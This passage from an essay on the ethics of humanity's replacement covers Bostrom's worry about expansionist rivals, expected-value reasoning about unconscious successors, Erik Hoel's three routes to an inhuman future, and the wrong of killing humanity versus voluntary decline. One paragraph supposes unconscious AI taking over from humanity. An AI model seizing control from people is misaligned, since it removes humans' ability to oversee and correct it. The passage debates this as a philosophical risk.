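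Beings who enjoy life might also survive alongside more efficient ones, with an ever smaller share of the total. People who kept only the sunlight that reaches the Earth would have half a billionth of the Sun's output, but they could live as well as people do now. Bostrom doubts they could keep it forever against rivals whose only aim was to expand.

Replacing humanity would be risky because its successors might not be conscious. Suppose someone values a future of conscious successors 70% as highly as a human future, considers a future of unconscious ones worthless, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the successors would be conscious. For that person, the expected value of replacement is 56% of the value of a human future. There is no agreed test for consciousness that could confirm the 80% estimate, and if unconscious successors replaced humanity completely, nobody might be left to notice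 the mistake.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2022) argues in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* that keeping humanity human should be a basic moral aim, about as important as avoiding extinction. To judge whether a civilisation is still human, he asks whether it could appreciate Shakespeare and whether its life still resembles anything in the plays. People who lived for centuries and settled other planets could easily pass this test. He admits that a human future might include wars and even another holocaust, but he still prefers it to an inhuman one.

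Hoel describes three ways to fail the test. In the first, parents edit their children's genes. He uses a rule from evolutionary biology, in which a gene for altruism can spread if

rb + Bₑ > c

Here, b is the benefit to relatives, r is how closely related they are, Bₑ is the benefit to the wider group, and c is the cost to the altruist. If r is ½, b is 4, Bₑ is 2 and c is 3, the gene can spread. Parents who care only about their own family would ignore Bₑ and reject the gene, since ½ × 4 is less than 3. Hoel fears that their descendants would be brilliant, healthy and contemptuous of everyone else. But many parents want kind children, and a society could limit gene editing to preventing disease.

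In the second, people merge into a single mind. Surgeons once treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain, and some of these patients then behaved as if they had two separate streams of consciousness. Hoel infers that connecting two people's brains closely enough might turn two streams into one. A global mind could therefore end billions of individual lives even if every body survived. The hope that people could keep up with AI by linking their brains to machines and to one another could carry this risk.

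In the third, unconscious AI takes over. Hoel cites a 2020 survey in which fewer than 18% of philosophers thought that a "Chinese room" would understand Chinese. In this thought experiment by John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent replies by following rules in books. The result suggests that most philosophers think intelligent behaviour is possible without understanding, but we can't infer from it how likely AI is to be unconscious. In the same survey, about 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious.

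Hoel also argues that human ethics can't judge a truly inhuman society, asking what murder could mean to a digital mind with endless copies. This conflicts with his calling such societies horrifying, because if human ethics doesn't apply to them, we can't conclude that they would be bad. His other argument, that being human is valuable in itself, avoids this problem but will persuade only those who already share the intuition. One reader replied that human nature is the first thing we should get rid of, because people wipe out other species and ignore the future consequences of their actions. That is a reason to change some human traits, but it hardly shows that whatever replaced humanity would be better.

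How humanity ended would matter as well as what came next. A successor that killed eight billion people would have done them a terrible wrong, however happy and wise its civilisation later became. But humanity could also disappear without anyone being killed. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and after 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, eight billion people would have dwindled to about one. If everyone had chosen this freely and lived well, people who object only to wrongs done to individuals would have little reason to object. Faggella would want to know whether the successors were worthy, while Hoel would regard humanity's end as a tragedy even if they were.
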